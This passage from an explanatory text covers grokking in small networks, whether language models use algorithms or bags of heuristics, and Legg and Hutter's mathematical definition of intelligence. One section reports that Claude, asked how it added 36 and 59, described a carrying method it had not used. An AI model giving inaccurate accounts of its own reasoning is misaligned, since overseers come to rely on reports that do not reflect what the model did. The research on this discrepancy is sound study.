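Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method the trained network used, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities calculated from a network's internals that change smoothly before its behaviour changes.

The first, restricted loss, keeps only the five circles and throws away the rest of the network's output. It falls as the circle method improves. The second, excluded loss, throws away the five circles and keeps the rest, and they calculated it on the training data. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it comes to depend on the circles. Training had three phases:

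| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. The circle circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the usual graphs showed almost no sign of it. The network was still bad at unseen sums because its memorising parts were still active and produced useless output for them. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removed these parts. Weight decay is a training rule that penalises large weights, which shrinks any that do little to reduce the training error.

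*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that scores with a threshold can make steady improvement look like a jump. Accuracy is such a score, because a nearly right answer counts as wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation here, because the loss on unseen sums also dropped suddenly, and loss does reflect partial improvement.

A serious limitation of the two measures is that you need to know the final circles to calculate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards, but had no general way to predict when it would come.

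### Why the general method wins

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network can change its method even after it gets every training example right, because training continues to reward greater confidence. Greater confidence requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the most efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the most confidence for a given size of weights.

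Memorising gets less efficient as the training data grows, because the network has to store each new example. The circle method is as efficient for ten thousand sums as for a thousand. So there should be a critical amount of data above which the general circuit is more efficient than memorising. If the general circuit also takes longer to learn, the network will grok, meaning it will memorise first and generalise later.

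Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. The more random answers a network had to store, the larger the weights it needed to reach the same confidence. The amount of data did not affect the size of the weights needed by networks that used the circle method.

The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported. If you continue training a grokked network on only a small part of the table, memorising becomes more efficient than the general circle method, so the network should lose that method, even though nothing in the smaller set contradicts it. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called it ungrokking. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect where this happened, as the theory had also predicted.

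They also looked for semi-grokking, where the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, including one that settled at 83 per cent accuracy on unseen sums. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allowed semi-grokking but didn't require it.

Networks can grok without weight decay, as one did in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. This is the main problem for the theory, and Varma and colleagues admit that it makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that ordinary training has a weaker effect of the same kind, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer when weight decay is low.

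### Why it arrives late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay in generalising to the features a network starts with. Features are the patterns in the input that its units respond to, and at first they are random. In lazy training, the network hardly changes its features and fits the data by mixing them in different proportions. In rich training, it changes the features themselves. A network groks if its initial features can fit the training examples but are unsuited to the general rule, and if it is slow to learn better ones. Grokking also requires an intermediate amount of data, because a network with too little never generalises and one with plenty does so without a delay.

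In the paper's simplest example, the right answer depends on the square of a quantity, but the network's first features are mostly suited to straight lines. The network first fits something close to a straight line, which makes it worse on unseen cases. Its features line up with the squared quantity only later.

Kumar and colleagues had two good pieces of evidence. First, a small network grokked clock arithmetic without weight decay while the overall size of its weights increased, which contradicts any theory in which grokking always requires weights to shrink. The second came from changing a single setting that multiplies the network's output. When this setting is high, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change and training is lazy. As they turned it down, grokking gradually disappeared in the same kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues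 had studied, until the network learned the general method almost as soon as it learned its training examples.

This shows that the delay is not essential to learning the rule. However, Kumar and colleagues do not say exactly how much data or time a network needs. Their theory also doesn't obviously predict ungrokking, since nothing in it seems to explain why a network that already has good features would lose them.

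The two theories are largely compatible because they mainly address different questions. Circuit efficiency concerns which method a network ends up with, while the lazy-to-rich theory concerns when it gets there. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of lazy training. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

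### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that neural networks can add by methods other than the circle method. They trained many networks on clock arithmetic with 59 numbers and found several methods that gave perfect answers.

They call the method described above the Clock. Another method, the Pizza, starts from the same circle but uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at an angle of 231.4°. Doubling that angle and subtracting a full turn gives 102.9°, so the answer is again 2. In effect, the network computes which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

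The Pizza, unlike the Clock, has trouble with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The networks compensated by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, but with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

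The method a network learned depended on its design. The Clock has to multiply numbers from the two inputs, and a transformer can do this with attention, the component that combines information from different parts of its input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from Clock to Pizza. Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34.31 per cent of their one-layer transformers had arranged the numbers in circles. Others had used lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out in detail how those networks added.

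All these networks are equally good at addition if we define ability purely by behaviour, but they have different abilities if we define it by mechanism. We can't tell from a perfect score which ability a network has.

### Simpler models and larger ones

Grokking also occurs in models much simpler than a transformer. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it can happen in ridge regression, a statistical method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs while penalising large weights. The model fits its training data early, performs badly on new cases for a long time, and eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate on them. Xu and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by changing the training settings, and concluded that grokking is not an inherent flaw of deep learning. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), researchers can predict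 when grokking will occur in some of these simple models from the amount of data and the training settings.

Grokking is harder to predict in neural networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the measured speeds of memorising and generalising to predict where grokking would occur, and found five cases beyond the predicted limit. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a law for the delay before a network generalises, but describes the reason for the delay as unresolved. There may be no single reason, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that delays can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar.

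It is also unclear how much this matters outside small, tidy tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up. Language models are a harder case still, because they are usually trained on most of their text only about once, rather than on the same examples many times.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten saved versions from its pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low, and measured generalisation by scores on tests of maths, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They found no point at which the whole model grokked. But when they matched groups of training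 passages with similar test questions, the test scores rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, a pattern they call local grokking.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by when the model began to consistently answer them correctly, so each group's score was bound to jump at about that point, whatever the cause. They also acknowledge that the model's loss can become low on passages it hasn't reached yet, which earlier researchers might have called generalisation rather than memorisation.

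OLMoE contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Li and colleagues' more interesting finding was that the routes different passages took through the experts became more alike after the loss had levelled off, and that this correlated with better test scores. Something useful was probably still changing inside the model, but this falls well short of showing that it replaced memorised answers with a general rule, as the small networks did.

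As of late 2026, it is well established that grokking happens in small networks and that the general method can form gradually before test scores suddenly jump. Grokking requires neither weight decay nor a transformer. Researchers can often speed it up or prevent it, but they have no single accepted theory of its cause, and the evidence for it in language models is limited.

### Does the network understand addition?

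Some researchers take the name "grokking" fairly literally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes it as a shift "from memorization to understanding". The "from memorization" part is accurate for the addition network. The finished network is unlike Block's table of conversations because it correctly answers thousands of sums that were not in its training data, using a method we can write in a line of trigonometry. It is arguably also ahead of a pocket calculator, because it learned the rule that a calculator's designers had to supply.

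The second half is harder to defend. If you change one of the numbers in a sum, the network gives the right new answer, so it passes a simple version of the "what if" test. But it only has symbols for 113 numbers, so you can't ask it to add modulo 7, to subtract, or to say what time it will be four hours after nine o'clock. It also can't explain its method, which took five researchers a good deal of work to explain. Whether it has compressed anything depends on whether you count the method or the weights. The method is short, but the networks in the original experiment used about 400,000 weights to fill in a table of 9,312 entries.

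The learning curve doesn't show whether a network understands what it has learned. Ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum, can produce the same curve, and few people would say that it understands anything. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) cites an earlier paper whose title describes such a model as one that "groks without understanding". A network that Kumar and colleagues had tuned not to grok would learn the rule without the delay, and it would be odd to say that it understood addition less because it had learned it sooner.

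Ungrokking seems to be the best reason to resist the name "grokking". A network that has learned the general rule for clock arithmetic loses it when trained further on only a few sums, though it still gets those sums right. People forget things too, but a pupil who understood clock arithmetic wouldn't normally lose the idea because her teacher kept setting her the same few sums. The network's general rule for one closed task is an achievement, and probably part of what we mean by understanding, but the network keeps the rule only as long as it is the most efficient way to fit the training data.

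## Do large language models understand, or do they use many small heuristics?

The networks that grok clock arithmetic are small and do one task. A large language model is a transformer, usually with billions of weights, that learns from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next token (a word, part of a word, or a number). It might learn general methods for tasks such as addition, as some of the small networks did. Or it might learn what researchers call a bag of heuristics, a large set of narrow rules that together give mostly right answers.

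### Adding by vote

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) do arithmetic. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and noted when this changed the answer. In the smaller Llama model, the components that mattered formed a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of its performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (the network's units), or 1.5 per cent, were enough to do the arithmetic.

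Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. No neuron has to work out that the answer is 158, because 158 can win by collecting the most votes. The first rule in this table is the real one, and the others are made up to show how the voting works:

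| Rule | 148 | 157 | **158** | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | **4** | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristic neurons. When they switched off every neuron that followed one kind of rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and usually fell less on other problems. In earlier versions of Pythia, they found that the heuristics built up gradually during training. Unlike a network that groks, Pythia showed no sign of replacing one method with another.

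The classification was fairly loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if there was more than 60 per cent overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the rule covered. The researchers chose the kinds of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. But the switching-off experiments are good evidence that many of the neurons did roughly what their labels described.

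### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, along with Llama 3.1, and concluded that they do use an algorithm. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

The models stored each number in the shape of a helix, or spiral. One part records the number's size along a line, and the rest records its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle of 10, each step is 36°. In the sum 36 + 59, the last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216° and 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. That is position 5, so the answer ends in 5. The same calculation on the circle of 100 gives 95. This is the Clock method from the small networks. Ordinary addition also needs the line, because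 95 and 195 are at the same place on every circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing a model's internal record of a number with one calculated from the helix formula. For addition, this restored the right answer nearly as well as the model's own record. But they could not find the step where the model combines the two rotations. The helix also explained multiplication, division and simple algebra less well.

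The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 implements a heuristic in the first description and detects a position on the circle of ten in the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons mostly repeated every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, which would look like rules about odd numbers and last digits. The papers still differ on whether these rules are separate or share one underlying structure. For addition, the helix experiments suggest a shared structure. But GPT-J got about a fifth of the sums wrong, so if it has an algorithm, it doesn't carry it out reliably.

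### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced most of the model's neurons with millions of "features" that are easier to interpret, then followed how these affected one another. The model worked on the sum along two paths at once:

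- On the rough path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to "the sum is near 92".
- On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5".

The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1 from one column to the next.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence of the method it used, even when the explanation describes a correct method.

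The feature for adding 6 and 9 is a narrow rule, but the model used it in varied contexts. For example, it was active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is a modest kind of transfer, because the model had one rule it could apply wherever it needed to add 6 and 9, rather than separate rules for sums and for dating journals.

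Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked. They say it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it shows only a small part of what the model does.

### A board inside the network

Many tasks require a model to track a situation as well as calculate. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works. Researchers often look for one in networks trained on Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own.

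In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games written as lists of moves, such as "D3, C5". The training data included no boards or rules, but nearly all the moves the transformer predicted were legal. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the transformer's internal activity. It was right about more than 98 per cent of squares. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves mostly changed to fit that board. This result is better evidence than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the transformer used the information about the board.

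In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model.

In 2024 jylin04, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined how the Othello network computed the state of the board. In their LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, they reported that the network seemed to use many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also had a single algorithm.

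This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Li and colleagues showed what the network represents, and the later post was about how it calculates that representation. A person might also follow an Othello game with many small rules, since whether a disc flips depends only on the line it is in.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked instead whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that relied on the board would give those sequences the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had no Othello training before the labelling task scored 0.708, so learning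 the game had not helped.

The networks tended to treat different positions alike if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the board it drew still had the right set of legal moves. The network had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

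In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. This let him predict where they would be, but it didn't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton explained their motion with a law of gravity, which also applies to falling apples and tides. The force between the sun and a planet is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

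Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of positions in new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law behind its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses and positions, the same program found Newton's law.

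*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a transformer can do better than this. It traced much of the failure to how Vafa's team had presented the positions. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned only a rough map, on which a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network couldn't work out distances accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

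Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the actual coordinates, and added noise during training so that small prediction errors would not build up. The transformers then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also limited a transformer to the most recent positions, it represented forces instead, as in Newton's theory. Recent positions are enough for Newton's theory because, over a short interval, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and the one just before.

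So the original failure is not a general limit of transformers. However, Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted the network to find and chose restrictions that favoured it. Their simulations also had just one planet, moving round a fixed sun. Kepler's ellipses make it harder to say what counts as a mere heuristic, because they are a compact general rule, unlike the five nonsensical laws, but don't specify the force.

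### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind their fronts.

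They argue that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model gave a correct definition, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. The "potemkin rate", a measure of failure on these tasks after a correct definition, was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them.

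For the first figure, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean no better than chance, since guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27 per cent of the answers were wrong. This is lower than 0.55 suggests, but still high for models that had just given the correct definition.

A more basic objection is that the method assumes people who can define a concept can also use it. Economics students often learn the definition of "Pareto optimal" and then misidentify examples in the exam. Without human scores on the same questions, we can't tell how unusual the models' mistakes were. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it is a good reason not to treat a model's exam result like a student's.

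These models are also old by the standards of late 2026. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tests newer ones on pairs of matching cases, one flawed and one valid. In one set of 20 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every flawed case, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 and Fable 5.1 rejected 15. Opus and Sonnet objected to none of the valid cases, so they were not simply objecting to everything. With a different prompt, Fable rejected 18, though the improvement could easily be due to chance. As the title indicates, doing a calculation and recognising a flawed case are still different abilities.

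### Long puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The same method works for any number of discs, so the puzzle is a natural test of whether a model has a general method.

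In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to compare reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with standard versions of the same models. The standard models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share a fundamental limitation.

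*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes this. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the comment, some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and some puzzles had no solution. It also points out that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult. Lawsen later described the comment as a joke that got out of hand, but the complaint about impossible puzzles was correct.

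Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated part of Apple's study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, the models solved very large ones easily. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages. Output limits therefore explain only part of Apple's result.

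Occasional slips are also hard to distinguish from a missing method. Suppose a model uses the correct method but gets each move right only 99 per cent of the time. It will solve the three-disc puzzle 93 per cent of the time and the ten-disc puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. Its scores would collapse much like those of a model that had only learned rules for small puzzles. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand it.

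None of this sets a limit for models in late 2026, when Claude could help to produce a valid proof 17 million lines long.

### A shared workspace in Claude

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea of a global workspace from a theory in neuroscience. In that theory, specialised processes outside awareness do most of the brain's work, and a small amount of information becomes available to many of them at once. We can report that information and reason with it.

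The researchers looked for something similar in Claude with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when you slightly change each input. The lens picks out internal patterns linked to words the model could say. The researchers call the part of the model's activity made up of these patterns the J-space.

According to Anthropic, once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts. But it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions, which include reasoning that it doesn't write down.

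If this is right, the choice between understanding and heuristics is too simple to describe Claude. Much of its ordinary conversation may come from specialised processes, as the "bag of heuristics" view suggests. But it also has representations that many processes can share, so it doesn't need a separate record of France for every question about France. When we test whether a pupil understands something, we are partly testing for this kind of flexible use.

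The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, discuss the result in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the Anthropic report changed partly in response. This probably improved the report, but it makes their commentary less independent than an ordinary review. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on a model that anyone can download. It concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

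### Can enough heuristics add up to understanding?

The addition we learn at school is itself made of narrow rules. A pupil memorises the hundred sums of two single digits, such as 6 + 9 = 15, each of which covers only one case. When she also learns to work through the columns from right to left and carry, these sums become a general method for adding numbers of any length.

How the rules are organised therefore matters more than how many there are. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each made certain answers more likely, in no particular order. More neurons of that kind might make a model more accurate on numbers up to 1,000, but they wouldn't enable it to handle twenty-digit numbers. A model that writes out its working can do better, because it can use its heuristics on one column, write down the result and the carry, and go on to the next. This process is a general method, even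 though each step relies on a memorised rule.

People also use shortcuts. In *Why 2 + 2 = 5 Looks So Wrong* (1984), Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford reported that people reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. People can also be wrong about how they think. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the rightmost pair. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. So neither Claude's shortcuts nor its false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that it doesn't understand addition.

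Someone who understands addition can stop using a shortcut when it no longer works. We can test for this by changing the problem so that the familiar shortcuts fail but the general method still works. For example, we can pose 36 + 59 again in base eleven, where you carry when a column reaches eleven instead of ten. 6 + 9 is one eleven and 4, so you write 4 and carry 1. The next column is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 94. A pupil who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation, but a system that relies on the rule that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5 will give 95.

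One correct answer wouldn't settle the question, because base eleven also appears in textbooks and a model may have learned it separately. A better test would use an invented number system, give only a few examples, and then require much longer sums. Researchers could also switch off one component of the model while it adds. If the model then failed only on particular digits, that component probably held a narrow rule. If it began to fail at carrying in every number system, the model probably had a shared method. If a model passed the first test and had such a shared method, we could reasonably say that it understands addition in every sense we can test. None of the studies above combined the two tests on a leading model of 2026.

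## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically?

Adding in an invented number system tests only one ability. General intelligence is supposed to cover many, so a mathematical definition has to specify which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

In *A collection of definitions of intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some 70 informal definitions. They point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that several of the best-known ones rely on terms that themselves need defining. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which leaves abstract thinking undefined. Another definition, from 1921, included the knowledge a person already has, and by that standard a library might be intelligent. Legg and Hutter condensed what they thought essential into one sentence: intelligence measures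 "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This resembles McCarthy's later definition but adds breadth. They then defined each part of it mathematically.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent then chooses an action.

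In Legg and Hutter's example, you guess how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and you win a dollar if you are right. Your guess is the action, the coins you see are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the best guess is two, which is right 64 per cent of the time, while one is right only 32 per cent of the time. An intelligent agent would notice the bias and change its guess.

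Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to dogs, flies and computer programs as well as people, so they couldn't assume that the agent understands language. The reward therefore takes the place of instructions, like a biscuit given to a dog when it does what you want.

An agent's value in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which agent scores higher can depend on how early rewards are weighted against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly settles for 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after round 640. Legg and Hutter let each environment's rewards determine the weighting. They allowed only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so *V* is always between 0 and 1. Some of these environments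 give most of their reward early, which favours quick learners, while others give it late, which favours patient ones.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that you should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that intelligence tests already rely on it. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 next. We mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

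Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, makes "simpler" exact. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list would produce them. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. An environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

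The weights depend only on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment may still be easy, because it could have intricate workings and give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The full definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
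- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment, which is every environment whose behaviour a program can describe.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, which need 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is very good in the simplest and poor in the others, while agent B is more even:

| Environment | Bits | Weight | A's value | B's value | A's value × weight | B's value × weight |
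|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.256** | **0.253** |

A wins narrowly, although B does better in two of the three environments, because the first counts eight times as much as the third.

With the full set of environments, the measure ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it can play chess but can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. A basic learning program that only records which action brought reward after each observation scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, works through all possible futures and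 picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no heuristics because it leaves nothing out, but no computer could run it.

The formula does not measure how an agent chooses its actions or how long it spends on them. Legg and Hutter therefore accept that a gigantic look-up table like Block's would be highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Pei Wang would disagree, because for him intelligence means coping with too little knowledge and time.

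### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a reference machine, a computer that can run any program, and measure every program's length on it. On another machine, the first environment in the example might need a 3-bit program and the second a 2-bit one. The agents behave as before, but B now scores higher, 0.291 to 0.169.

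Legg and Hutter thought that *K* was nearly independent of the choice of machine. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to *K*. Ten extra bits hardly matter to a program a million bits long, but *K* is an exponent in the formula, so they can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Hutter himself helped show how serious this problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper describes an environment in which all later reward depends on the first action. If the agent does what AIXI would do, it never gets any reward again, and if it does anything else, it gets the maximum reward for ever. Leike and Hutter prove that one can choose a reference machine that gives this environment, for example, 99 per cent of the weight. The AIXI built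 for the original machine then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can come as close as you like to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose machines like these except to make this point. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010 using the lengths of the translators between machines, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard machine.

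"Entirely subjective" seems fair if Υ is supposed to be the one true scale of intelligence. The objection matters less for comparisons that come out the same way on every reference machine anyone would seriously propose. Deep Blue, for example, would probably score badly on all of them. But the close comparison between A and B can't be settled without choosing a reference machine.

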